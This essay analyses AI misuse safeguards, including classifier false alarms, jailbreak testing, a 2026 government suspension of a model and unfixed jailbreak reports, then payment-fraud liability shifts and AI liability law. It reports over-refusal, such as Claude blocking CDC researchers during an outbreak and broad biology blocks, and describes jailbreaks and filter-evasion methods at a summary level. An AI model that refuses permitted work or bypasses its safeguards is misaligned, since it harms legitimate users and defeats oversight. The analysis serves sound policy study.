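Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model but differ in their safeguards, and Anthropic gives Mythos 5 only to vetted organisations that defend important software. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic's launch announcement, describes several safeguards on Fable 5. Anthropic trains the model to decline dangerous requests, and safety classifiers screen for hacking, risky biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival product. If a classifier is triggered, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user gets a notice. Anthropic also now keeps business customers' conversations with Fable 5 for 30 days to spot misuse spread over many requests.

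Handing a request to a weaker model burdens legitimate users less than refusing it, because they still get an answer. Attackers gain little because the weaker model, Opus 4.8, lacks the reasoning ability to complete the riskiest requests, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

No classifier can separate harmless requests from harmful ones perfectly, so Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls this the safety margin. A wide margin catches harmful requests that look less harmful than they are. It also limits the effect of minor jailbreaks, because a trick that barely gets past the classifier may unlock only the harmless requests in the margin, while the dangerous ones stay blocked.

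A bank makes the same trade-off when it declines a purchase that looks a little like fraud. The shop with the strict fraud rule lost money because it refused 25 good customers for each thief it stopped. With AI the ratio can be far worse, because dangerous requests are so rare. Suppose, using an invented figure, that 100 requests in a million are dangerous.

| Classifier setting | Dangerous requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked | Share of blocked requests that are harmless |
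|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow margin | 90 | 1,000 | 92% |
| Wide margin | 99 | 20,000 | 99.5% |

*Blocked requests per million.*

The wide margin catches nine more dangerous requests and blocks 19,000 more harmless ones. If a blocked user gets a somewhat worse answer from an older model, and this costs the user 50 cents on average, each extra catch costs about $1,060. That is far too much to prevent $20 of fraud, but it is well worth it for a request with a 1 in 100,000 chance of contributing to a $1 billion disaster, because the expected harm is $10,000. If the developer instead refused outright and each refusal cost the user $5, each extra catch would cost about $10,600, which is more than even that expected harm.

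### Who pays for the false alarms

According to Anthropic's early figures, Fable 5's classifiers were triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. That average is probably a poor guide to how much they affect any one user. At launch, Fable 5 passed most biology and chemistry questions to an older model, so a biologist would have triggered the classifiers constantly, while a novelist might never do so. Mowshowitz (2026), who thought Fable 5 was obviously the best model available, still called the range of blocked biology questions "(sometimes comically) broad" in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

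The biologist's complaint is fair, though how fair depends on the alternative. If Anthropic had delayed releasing Fable 5 until its classifiers were more precise, everyone would have used the older model for everything.

False alarms can also hurt people who never use the model, so too much caution can create an externality, just as too little can. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Claude blocked researchers at the CDC, the American public health agency, during a hantavirus outbreak. If a block like that slows the response to an outbreak, patients are harmed, and a developer that counts only annoyed users will miss that harm.

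Checking who is asking can reduce the burden on legitimate users. Anthropic planned to give a small number of life scientists a version of Fable 5 without the biology and chemistry safeguards. Banks similarly ask some customers for further proof before refusing a payment. These checks work best for people at large, well-known institutions, and a student or freelance security tester may find it much harder to qualify.

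### What testers have found

Classifiers greatly reduced jailbreaks even in early tests. SecurityInfoWatch's *Anthropic has a new way to protect large language models against jailbreaks* describes a trial in which 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a version of Claude protected by classifiers. Nobody got it to answer more than five of ten forbidden questions. In a separate test with 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts, the classifiers cut the success rate from 86 percent to 4.4 percent.

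By January 2026, more than 1,700 hours of testing and 198,000 attempts had produced no universal jailbreak of Anthropic's defences, according to CNAS. Testers did find narrower ones. If the attempts were all independent tries of the same kind, the chance of finding a universal jailbreak would be below about 1 in 66,000 per try, with 95 percent confidence. That estimate would not apply to an attacker with a better method.

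The next month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, introduced a better attack that needs no access to a model's inner workings. In April, AISI testers found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours.

Accounts differ on how far the institute got in jailbreaking Fable 5. Anthropic's launch announcement reports that an outside bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, and that the institute "made progress towards one" in a brief test. CNAS reports that the institute had a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours, and within days had extended it to long tasks in which the model acts on its own. CNAS attributes this to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the document of safety tests published with the model. The card's summary calls breaking the cyber safeguards "extremely difficult (though not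 impossible)".

These statements can all be true if the jailbreak worked on some hacking tasks but not on a wide range of them. Even so, "extremely difficult" is a generous description of something a skilled team partly managed within days. But few criminals have such a team, and Anthropic says it aims to make jailbreaks slow and costly enough that it can catch people before they use one widely.

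Fable 5 did better against jailbreak techniques that were already public. One of Anthropic's outside partners sent it single requests for help with cyberattacks, both plainly and using 30 of these techniques, and it complied with none.

People still announced that they had broken it. Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* that the restriction on cyberattacks "was bypassed within days". SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic examined the examples behind the first public claim and replied that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5, while the others contained only general information from public sources. The fallback makes such claims harder to judge, since an answer in a Fable 5 session may come from Opus 4.8.

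Safeguards did worse in other tests that summer. Constantin reports that researchers at Cisco got information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five exchanges, with success rates as high as 88 percent. Those rates do not measure how much the information would have helped someone make a weapon.

Some gaps will probably remain because filters cost money to run. Quanta Magazine describes an experiment by a team including Jaiden Fairoze of Berkeley, in which certain disguised requests got past the filters on Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok because the filters could not interpret them. The more capable models behind the filters could interpret the requests, and answered them. A developer could narrow this gap with a filter as capable as the model, but might then pay for nearly twice as much computing on every answer.

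For the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity. The classifiers may be a large part of the reason, since the related Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models had. In November, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026* (Epoch AI, November 2026) reported that Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, up from the previous high of 169. Fable 5.1's good result is not enough to show that either new model is safe, because a jailbreak of a more capable model can enable more harm.

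### The suspension of Fable 5

In June 2026, the US government came close to a zero-tolerance policy. Within days of Fable 5's release, researchers at Amazon found a way to get it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one of them. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* reports that Amazon told Anthropic first. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly also raised concerns with US officials about the abilities of leading models in general.

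On Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Because it could not check users' nationality, it switched both models off worldwide that day. Its other models stayed available.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the government's letter cited national security without giving details, and officials supplied evidence only verbally. According to CNAS, the administration said the jailbreak came from a "highly credible trusted partner", and it acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access to the model. The Pentagon had already named Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and senior officials had clashed with the company over domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

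There was still a reasonable case for the order. By Anthropic's own account, the unrestricted model could find and exploit flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Officials had no agreed way to tell a minor jailbreak from a serious one, and they had evidence from only three days of public use. If the jailbreak had been serious, a short suspension would have done much less harm than a wave of attacks on hospitals and banks.

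Anthropic objected that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. Security specialists disputed that anything had gone wrong. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes an argument that a developer cannot remove the ability Amazon had used "without making the model worse at fixing bugs". Willison feared that officials without technical knowledge would ban any model that could help people secure their code.

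Later evidence supported the critics, since all eight other models Anthropic tried could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but it reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected American organisations. In a letter quoted in *Fable's Return and Fallout*, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote of "significant progress" in the talks. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier, which flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

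The new classifier blocks Amazon's method in over 99 percent of cases, but someone who made 100 independent attempts, each with a 1 percent chance of success, would have a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic says the few answers that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker. It may also notice the repeated attempts and close the account, which is one reason to keep conversations for 30 days.

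The episode weakens the case for zero tolerance. Users everywhere, including people defending their own systems, lost access to the model for nearly three weeks because of a method that seems to have given attackers nothing new. The government eventually accepted a model that its maker still expected people to jailbreak. Anthropic reports that the government's own testers at CAISI found both the old and the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong".

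But the order led Anthropic to start work on the severity scale, offer officials earlier access, and promise to watch for jailbreak reports around the clock. The power to suspend a model may be worth having even if this jailbreak did not justify using it.

### Jailbreaks that stay open

Anthropic fixed Amazon's jailbreak in under three weeks, while one of its main products was switched off. Other reports seem to wait much longer.

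In December 2026, iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), an article on a Greek technology site, described a researcher who had reported a jailbreak to Anthropic and been told it was "resolved". The same prompts still worked on Claude when the researcher retried them a few days before the company's shares went on sale in November. The story originated in *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side*, an article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. AInauten's *Forscher zeigt branchenweite Lücken in LLM-Sicherheitsfiltern auf* names the researcher as Dave Kuszmar, who found flaws in nearly all the major models and wants companies to deploy them more slowly.

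*Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) is an official record of the jailbreak known as Inception, which worked on services from eight companies with almost the same wording. It was published by the CERT Coordination Center, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that helps researchers report flaws. The centre notified Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and others on 6 March 2025 and published the note 50 days later. It wrote that various companies had changed their services to prevent the jailbreak, but of the seven companies listed in the note, only DeepSeek had sent a statement. DeepSeek said the report described a traditional jailbreak, not a deeper flaw in the system.

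If Kuszmar's test was sound, Inception still worked on Claude 20 months after the centre notified Anthropic, far longer than the 90 days usually allowed to fix a software flaw. The claim rests on that one person's test. Anthropic may never have fixed the jailbreak, or may have fixed it in one model only for it to reappear in a later one. It may also have decided that blocking the jailbreak did not justify more false alarms, since the centre rated it "low severity" on its own.

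A second report is weaker still. ClawdBytes' *Cross-Model Context Inheritance in Anthropic's Claude* (2026) relays a researcher's complaint that Anthropic went 94 days without giving a substantive answer about a different flaw. On the 58th day, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, reportedly with the flaw still in it. The researcher reported it again three days later and got no reply. This is only the researcher's account.

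The bounty programme 0DIN provides broader evidence. Its falling counts suggest that old jailbreaks stop working on Anthropic's best models, but that many survive at least one new release.

Leaving a minor jailbreak unfixed can be sensible, because every added restriction makes the system somewhat less useful to honest users. But a researcher who reports a jailbreak and hears nothing for months cannot tell whether the company decided to leave it open or never read the report.

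### The limit set by open-weight models

A safeguard on a closed model helps only while attackers have no equally good model without one. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The gap is wider in hacking, where Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026).

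A delay of that length is useful if defenders act in the meantime. At the median patching time of 87 days, owners would fix about half of the vulnerable systems in three months and about three-quarters in six. The benefit shrinks once an open-weight model can do the same task. Attackers can then switch to that model, while blocking the task on a closed model still hinders honest users as much as before. Developers therefore have a reason to keep updating the safety margin, blocking new abilities and unblocking old ones.

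Closed models will still attract some criminals after that point, because very large models need expensive hardware and renting access to a model is easier than running one. The Russian-speaking seller that Mascellino describes built a hacking service on jailbroken Claude models rather than on a free alternative.

The maker of an open-weight model can't rely on classifiers, but it can leave dangerous material out of the training data. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81 percent, which doubled its failure rate, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, October 2026). But its predecessor had scored only 33 percent, so the removal undid only about a sixth of the improvement, and Moonshot still released a model far better at hacking than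 its last one.

Defenders lose the skill too, and Moonshot cannot re-enable it for a hospital's security team as Anthropic can for its vetted partners. Someone with enough expertise and computing power may be able to restore it by training the downloaded model on the missing material. Removing more of the skill would probably make the model worse at finding and fixing bugs, for the reason critics gave in June. Moonshot would then lose users, while most of the benefit would go to people who don't use its models.

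## Does making a different party pay reduce losses?

The usual remedy for an externality like Moonshot's is a liability shift, a change in rules or law that moves a loss from one party to another. Proposals to make AI developers liable for misuse use the same idea. Payments are a good test of it because card networks and regulators changed the rules on known dates, and fraud data exist from before and after.

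### Chip cards in the United States

A magnetic stripe gives the same data every time, so a thief who copies it has a working duplicate of the card. A chip produces a new code for each purchase, which makes copied data almost useless. In 2011 and 2012, the American card networks announced that from 1 October 2015, a shop would bear the loss from in-person fraud if the bank had issued a chip card and the shop had no terminal to read it. The bank would still pay if both had adopted chips or neither had.

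Banks and shops had each been waiting for the other to adopt chip cards, and the rule ended that delay. A bank that issued chip cards early could pass fraud losses to shops without chip terminals, so it gained by going first, and the shops then had to follow. In 2015, fewer than 5 percent of in-person purchases used a chip in both the card and the terminal. By 2022, nearly 90 percent of those made with credit cards and ordinary debit cards did.

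Fraud did not fall to match. In a briefing for the Kansas City Fed, part of the American central bank, the economist Fumiko Hayashi calculated fraud rates for ordinary debit cards. She separated the networks that traditionally used signatures, such as Visa and Mastercard, from those that used PINs. (The industry calls them dual-message and single-message networks.)

| | Counterfeit, 2015 | Counterfeit, 2021 | Lost or stolen, 2015 | Lost or stolen, 2021 |
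|---|---|---|---|---|
| US signature networks | 9.0 | 9.1 | 1.6 | 4.5 |
| US PIN networks | 3.2 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| France and Australia | – | about 0.1 | – | under 1 |

*Fraud in basis points of in-person purchases. The French and Australian figures include credit cards.*

Chips were meant mainly to stop counterfeiting. On the signature networks, the counterfeit fraud rate fell to 6.6 basis points in 2017, but by 2021 it was back at its 2015 level and was about 90 times the rate in France and Australia.

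A large part of the reason is probably that American cards still had a magnetic stripe. A criminal can hide a reader in a fuel pump, copy the stripes on customers' cards, and make duplicates with deliberately damaged chips. When a terminal cannot read the chip, it may fall back to the stripe. The bank generally bears the loss from such a purchase, so a shop with a chip terminal has little reason to refuse it. The bank could decline every stripe purchase, but that would also turn away honest customers with worn-out chips.

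The other gap was the missing PIN. A chip shows that the card is genuine, but not that the person holding it is the owner. Many countries introduced chips and PINs together. The American signature networks kept signatures instead, then stopped requiring them in 2018, and their rate of lost-or-stolen fraud almost tripled. A PIN also makes a copied stripe harder to use, which may be why counterfeiting declined only on the PIN networks, although some criminals record PINs as well.

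The rule moved losses from banks to merchants. On the signature networks, merchants lost 7.9 basis points to in-person fraud in 2021, banks 4.3 and cardholders 2.5. Shops became liable in 2015 and fuel stations in October 2020, and merchants' losses rose sharply from 2015 to 2017 and again from 2019 to 2021. But the networks decide whether a purchase needs a PIN. The rule gave shops a reason to buy terminals, while the banks, whose losses had fallen, had less reason to press for PINs or to get rid of the stripe.

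These figures rest partly on Hayashi's estimates of how each network's purchases divided between shops and the internet, and the fraud data come only from large banks. Nobody knows how much counterfeiting there would have been without chips, and it could have been much higher if criminals were copying more magnetic stripes.

Britain's experience suggests that chips reduce counterfeit fraud when they replace the stripe almost everywhere. According to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the banks' trade association, counterfeit fraud on British cards fell from £36.9 million in 2016 to £4.7 million in 2025, less than 1 percent of all card fraud. Criminals still copy the stripes of British cards, but they usually have to use the copies in countries without chip and PIN. PINs have been less effective. Fraud on lost and stolen British cards cost £109.8 million in 2025, partly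 because thieves watch people type their PINs and partly because contactless payments usually don't need one.

### Where the card thieves went

Many countries that adopted chips in the 2000s saw card-not-present fraud rise steeply right afterwards. Hayashi (2025), in *Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States*, did not find the same displacement in American debit data. On the signature networks, the card-not-present fraud rate rose from 14.3 basis points in 2013 to 16.9 in 2015, before chips could have had much effect. It rose more slowly after that. On the PIN networks, the rate fell between 2017 and 2019.

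One possible explanation, a discouraging one, is that thieves had little need to move online because they could still use copied stripes and stolen cards in shops. The other is that American companies sold so much online by 2015 that they had already invested in tools to detect fraud there. Both may be true. Either way, the growth of online shopping probably explains more of the increase in American online fraud than chip cards do, since online debit purchases on the signature networks grew fivefold between 2011 and 2021.

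Displacement was temporary where it did happen. The card-not-present fraud rate in Australia and France had been falling since the mid-2010s, though it stayed above 20 basis points until 2019 in Australia and 2020 in France. Banks and shops there had adopted stronger identity checks, replaced card numbers with tokens and begun to monitor payments in real time.

One of these identity checks, 3D Secure, asks an online buyer for something like a one-time passcode or a fingerprint. In the United States, the merchant is usually liable for losses from online fraud, but liability shifts to the bank if the buyer has passed a 3D Secure check. Fewer American merchants than European ones have added this step at checkout, perhaps because they fear that customers will give up before paying. On the signature networks, merchants' online losses rose from 10.0 basis points in 2011 to 13.4 in 2021, while banks'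 losses stayed at about 4.

### Compulsory identity checks in Europe

Since 2020, European Union rules have required strong customer authentication for most electronic payments, rather than leaving the choice to merchants. The payer must prove their identity in at least two ways, such as with a password and a registered phone. This is mainly a mandate, but the law behind it also protects customers from liability if their bank doesn't ask for the check. They do not bear the loss from a fraudulent payment unless they were part of the fraud.

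The rules apply across the European Economic Area (EEA), which is the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. The EU's banking regulator, the EBA (2025), and the European Central Bank found that card fraud was 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the EEA, where the law does not require the check and sellers often skip it. Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus maintains low payment fraud levels despite rising European risk* (2025) reports that payments without the check had higher fraud rates in every country.

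The factor of 17 surely overstates the check's effect, because cross-border payments are riskier in general, even between two countries that both require the check. The comparison within countries is more convincing, because payments made without the check have more fraud even though many of them fall under exemptions meant for low-risk purchases.

Total losses from payment fraud in the area still rose, from €3.5 billion in 2023 to €4.2 billion in 2024. Fraud was stable at about 0.002 percent of the value of all payments, but that total includes very large bank transfers, so the share is a poor measure of card fraud. Card losses rose by 29 percent to €1.33 billion, and losses on credit transfers (payments from one bank account to another) rose by 16 percent to €2.2 billion. Each rose by about €300 million, so the increase did not come only from payments where the check works poorly.

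Criminals got around the check by using exempt payments, including small contactless purchases. These purchases made up 79 percent of card payments without the check in 2024, according to European Business Magazine's *Europe’s €4.2 Billion Fraud Problem*. Criminals also persuaded customers to pass the check for them. For example, a caller who claims to be from the bank's fraud department may ask for the passcode just sent to the victim's phone.

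Britain has similar checks, and its total losses from card fraud in online, phone and postal purchases hardly changed, from £432 million in 2016 to £424 million in 2025. Criminals used 1.4 million British cards in 2016, at an average loss of £300 per card, and 3.2 million in 2025, at an average of £132. UK Finance credits the checks with lowering the average loss. Banks refund nearly all of these customers, but more than twice as many now have to report a fraud and replace a card.

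The check also did little to protect people who were tricked into making a transfer themselves. Customers bore about 85 percent of fraud losses on credit transfers in 2024, mainly because of such scams. A European bank that had confirmed who was paying often owed nothing if a criminal had lied to the customer about where the money was going, so it had a much stronger reason to check the customer's identity than to question the payment.

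### Refunds for scam victims in Britain

Britain has tried to shift losses from authorised push payment (APP) scams from victims to banks. In these scams, a criminal tricks the victim into sending a bank transfer, for example to buy a car that does not exist. Many large banks joined a voluntary refund code in 2019. In 2023, its members refunded 68 percent of the money their customers lost to these scams. Other firms refunded 17 percent, excluding one bank with its own refund guarantee.

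Since 7 October 2024, banks and other payment firms have had to refund eligible victims up to £85,000 per claim, usually within five working days. They may deduct up to £100, and they may refuse a customer who ignored warnings or was otherwise careless, unless the customer was vulnerable. The rule does not cover payments abroad or to cryptocurrency exchanges.

The victim's bank and the bank that received the money each pay half of the refund. Under the old code, the receiving bank did not have to contribute, although it had opened the criminal's account and could watch money arrive and leave. Splitting the cost gives both banks a reason to act, but only half as strong as if they bore all of it. Suppose a new check on incoming payments costs £40 for every £100 of fraud it stops. The receiving bank now saves £50 in refunds and should buy it. If the check cost £60, the bank would not buy it,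 although customers and banks together would be £40 better off.

The Payment Systems Regulator, or PSR, hired a consultancy to find out whether the rule had worked. For Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), the consultants asked 23 firms, which handle 95 percent of payments on Britain's main instant transfer system, for monthly data. They dated each scam by the day of the payment. They counted only losses that victims reported within six months, because otherwise older scams would have had longer to come to light. They then fitted an equation of this form:

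monthly losses = α + β₁·(transition) + β₂·(after the rule) + summer effects + error.

Here α is the normal level between April and December 2023. The transition term covers the first nine months of 2024, when banks were already preparing, and β₂ is the change in the year after the rule began. Separate terms for June to September account for the summer peak in scams. The estimate for β₂ was a fall of £6.1 million a month (21 percent), or £73 million a year. Other reasonable choices of months gave falls between £5.5 million and £7.7 million a month. The share of scam losses that victims got back rose from 54 to 65 percent.

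### Did the refund rule cause the fall?

We cannot tell from the equation whether making a different party pay reduced losses. The rule applied to every firm on the same day, so there was no unaffected group for comparison, and the data cover just 30 months. At the same time, in October 2024, more firms began checking whether the name a customer types matches the name on the account, and the government gave banks longer to hold suspicious payments.

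Frontier Economics therefore looked at which firms improved. Before the rule, scam money's share of incoming payments was 25 to 40 times as high at the worst firms as at the best. The five worst firms then cut that share by between 52 and 94 percent, while the five best cut theirs by at most 23 percent, and some did not improve at all. This fits the incentive argument, since the firms with the most fraud faced the largest new bills. But a firm that had an unusually bad 2023 would probably have improved anyway, and a firm with weak defences has more easy improvements to make.

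The interviews provide stronger evidence of cause. One firm outside the old code expected its refunds to rise from a small amount to as much as £20 million a year. Its chief executive led a review, and the firm introduced new detection models and began holding risky payments for investigation. It told the consultants that the expected cost was "the main driver behind the investment". A large bank that already refunded its customers said the rule had not changed its plans for outgoing payments, but that having to pay half of the sending bank's refunds had strengthened the case for monitoring incoming payments.

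That difference between incoming and outgoing payments is good evidence of the rule's effect, because the old code had already given this bank a reason to protect its own customers, and the new rule added a reason to watch for criminals' accounts. The rule probably reduced fraud, but it is much less certain how much of the £73 million is due to it.

### Did customers become careless?

Before the rule, some people expected customers to become less careful and false claims to increase. The PSR now says there is no evidence of reckless behaviour.

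Banks have rejected only about 3 percent of claims by value because the customer was careless, but this may understate carelessness, since several banks complained that the exception is hard to use. The share of claims from repeat claimants is a better indicator. It was already growing before the rule and did not start growing faster afterward. Confirmed false claims were 0.5 percent of the total by value. Suspected false claims rose from about 1,500 to 2,600, but the whole increase came from one group of firms.

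The rule can hardly have made most consumers careless, however, because only 24 percent knew about it in January 2025. About half of scam victims had not tried to get their money back. Among people who had received a refund before, 53 percent were confident of getting one again, compared with 30 percent of victims who had not. Carelessness could become a larger problem as more people learn about the rule. Banks expect to see it first in small purchases from strangers online, where a customer may not bother to check the seller.

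### Fraud outside the refund rule

A more serious objection is that fraud may have moved elsewhere. Losses to scams that sent consumers' money abroad, which the rule does not cover, were about the same each year from 2020 to 2023, then rose from £21 million to £60 million by 2025. Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges grew from about £59 million to £153 million between 2023 and 2025, but that growth began before the rule and stopped soon after it took effect. Many of those payments are also counted in the figures that fell by 21 percent. Unauthorised fraud, in which someone uses a victim's card or account without permission, was almost unchanged.

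Criminals also changed their methods within the system. The number of scam payments fell after October 2024, but by June 2025 it had passed its 2023 peak. Some banks said criminals had begun asking victims for several small payments because a single large one was more likely to raise an alarm.

Frontier Economics worked out whether the rule was worth its cost under different assumptions.

| | £ million a year |
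|---|---|
| Fall in scams that victims reported within six months | +73 |
| Assumed fall in scams that take longer to report | +18 |
| Banks' extra spending on prevention, claims and reporting | −44 to −56 |
| Growth in scams that send money abroad, if the rule caused all of it | −39 |
| Net benefit | −4 to +8 |

*Victims also received £39 million a year more in refunds. The table leaves this out because it is a cost to banks.*

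Without the second and fourth rows, the benefit is £17 million to £29 million, the range the PSR quotes. The result depends heavily on how much fraud the rule displaces. If the rule prevented £91 million of scams, it breaks even when 38 to 52 percent of that amount moves elsewhere. Scams that send money abroad grew by an amount equal to 43 percent of the £91 million.

The consultants still think the rule's benefits probably exceeded its costs, because they assumed that fraud would otherwise have stayed at its 2023 level, when it might have risen. BioCatch, a company that sells fraud detection, recorded a 62 percent rise in attempted scams at nine British financial institutions in 2025, which supports their point. The table also leaves out the distress that victims were spared and the irritation of honest customers whose payments the banks delayed.

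### Why the banks' own figures show a rise

Three weeks before the evaluation came out, UK Finance reported that losses to APP scams rose 19 percent in 2025, from £484 million to £576 million. This figure and the evaluation's result measure different things.

| | Frontier Economics | UK Finance |
|---|---|---|
| Period | October 2024 to September 2025, compared with April to December 2023 | 2025, compared with 2024 |
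| Date of a scam | The day of the payment | The day the bank closed the case |
| Late reports | Leaves out scams reported after six months | Includes them |
| Payments covered | Consumers' transfers within Britain on the main instant system | Also payments abroad, on other systems and by businesses of all sizes |
| Result | Down 21% | Up 19% |

The date matters most for investment scams, because a victim may believe in a fake fund for a year or more. One claims company found that such cases took up to 18 months on average to report, so many of the investment scams in UK Finance's figures for 2025 began before the refund rule did. Losses from investment scams rose by £63 million, more than two-thirds of the whole increase.

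This does not explain the whole rise. With investment scams removed, UK Finance's figures for domestic consumer payments were still 21 percent higher in the second half of 2025 than in the second half of 2023. Frontier Economics found a 20 percent rise in its own data, sorted by claim date, and presents this as proof that the two datasets agree. It does prove that, but it does not explain the rise. Romance scams can also take a long time to report, and might account for part of it. Fraud may also have fallen at first and been growing again by late 2025, as the number of scam payments suggests. Another year of data, sorted by payment date, should settle this.

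### When a liability shift works

Making a party pay reduces losses only if that party can prevent them. British banks have done best against scams that redirect a payment, such as a false invoice that appears to come from the victim's solicitor. A name check or a warning can expose the switch. These scams made up over half of authorised push payment (APP) losses in 2020 and just under a quarter in 2025, although the decline began years before the refund rule. Losses to investment, purchase, romance and advance-fee scams rose by 35 percent in 2025, to £437 million. In these scams, the victim intends to pay the person who receives the money, so the name matches and the victim often dismisses the warning. Bank staff sometimes spend hours on the phone with someone who still refuses to believe it is a scam.

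UK Finance argues that websites and phone companies should pay as well, because 66 percent of APP cases start online and 17 percent by phone or text. The online cases, however, account for only 32 percent of the money lost, and UK Finance represents the banks, which want others to share the cost. Still, websites can do more to prevent fraud. When UK Finance shared information about criminals with one large platform, the platform detected 30 percent more fraudulent adverts. Such a platform earns money from the adverts and owes victims no refund under the rule that applies to banks.

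The new protection must also be nearly complete, because attackers look for whatever it leaves open. In 2022, about 10 percent of American in-person purchases still did not use both a chip card and a chip terminal. Hayashi found that counterfeiting on the signature networks caused average losses of 9 cents per $100. If all of it took place in a tenth of purchases, those purchases would lose roughly 90 cents per $100, and protecting the other nine-tenths would have achieved almost nothing. Removing the magnetic stripe would have done far more, but no single shop or bank could do that without leaving some customers unable to pay, because some cards and terminals still needed it.

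Total losses fall only if attackers have few equally profitable alternatives. Chip cards pushed thieves in France and Australia online, and losses there came down after banks protected online payments too. A liability rule with narrow limits makes total losses harder to reduce, because banks know which losses they will have to cover. Some smaller British firms said they had moved staff from work on other kinds of fraud to the scams they now had to refund.

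A liability shift can be fair even if it prevents little fraud. A refund spreads one victim's loss over a bank's many customers, and the British rule gave refunds to more victims, even if criminals moved some of their fraud abroad. The American shift can't be defended this way, because on the signature networks it moved losses from banks to merchants, and cardholders lost more to in-person fraud in 2021 than they had before the shift.

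## Rules that could keep AI misuse from becoming a tolerated loss

Britain's refund rule worked best against scams that the paying bank could detect. With AI misuse, the ability to prevent harm is spread across more organizations. A developer can block a request, but a bank may be better placed to stop the scam that follows, and only a hospital can patch its own machines. Moore sorts the possible rules for cybersecurity into safety standards set in advance, liability after harm occurs, mandatory disclosure, and liability for intermediaries such as internet providers. Lawmakers have begun to apply similar rules to AI, though many of the American measures are voluntary.

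### Negligence or strict liability

Liability deals with the externality because a developer that must compensate victims has to count their losses as its own. Under negligence, the developer pays only if it took too little care. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed this standard as a formula, in which a precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the harm it is expected to prevent. Under strict liability, the developer pays even if it was careful.

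In the first section's model, an industry that spends nothing on security causes losses of $100 million a year. Suppose outsiders bear all of these losses unless a court steps in.

| Rule | Security spending | Compensation paid | Loss left with victims | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | 0 | 0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Negligence, court requires the best level of care | 23.0 | 0 | 10.0 | 33.0 |
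| Negligence, court requires only common practice | 11.0 | 0 | 33.3 | 44.3 |
| Strict liability | 23.0 | 10.0 | 0 | 33.0 |

*Invented figures in $ million a year. Total cost is spending plus all losses, whoever bears them.*

A negligence rule prevents as much harm as strict liability if the court knows how much care to require. If the court instead relies on common practice, a careless industry sets its own standard. FAR.AI's minimum standard, made up of defences that some developers already run, would be a better guide than the average firm's behaviour.

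Strict liability avoids that problem. It also makes the developer pay for the $10 million of harm that good security doesn't prevent, so the developer has a reason to ask whether a risky ability is worth releasing at all.

Developers can fairly complain that strict liability makes them pay for other people's crimes. If a jailbroken model writes a scam message that a free tool would have written just as well, the jailbreak added nothing to the loss. Full compensation could also make banks and hospitals less careful. A court could charge the developer only for the part of the loss that the jailbreak added, and split the cost as the British refund rule does. But measuring that part would require expert witnesses on both sides, an expense that is reasonable after a large data theft but not after a $500 scam.

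### What victims can claim now

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and a person harmed by a defective product doesn't have to prove negligence. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the maker refuses. The maker also can't pay the victim less because a third party, such as a hacker, contributed to the harm.

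The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm) and damage to private property or data. It does not cover purely financial loss, so it would not help a pensioner who sent their savings to a scammer. Its preamble says that information is not a product, so a developer could argue that a dangerous answer is only information. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made it easier to sue over AI under national negligence law.

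In the United States, victims rely mainly on state law. Trout and colleagues trace how the worst reported incidents have grown from a made-up refund policy in 2022 to wrongful death cases in 2025. That August, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. In an earlier case against the companion service Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over the app's design, but not over ideas expressed in it.

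Those cases concern people who used a chatbot themselves. Someone harmed by another user must also show that the developer is responsible for what that user did. The writer Ashley St. Clair's lawsuit against xAI, filed in January 2026, is closer to AI misuse because other people had used the company's chatbot, Grok, to make sexualised images of her. Such a case is easier to bring than most because it involves one identifiable victim and one identifiable model.

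### When the loss is larger than the firm

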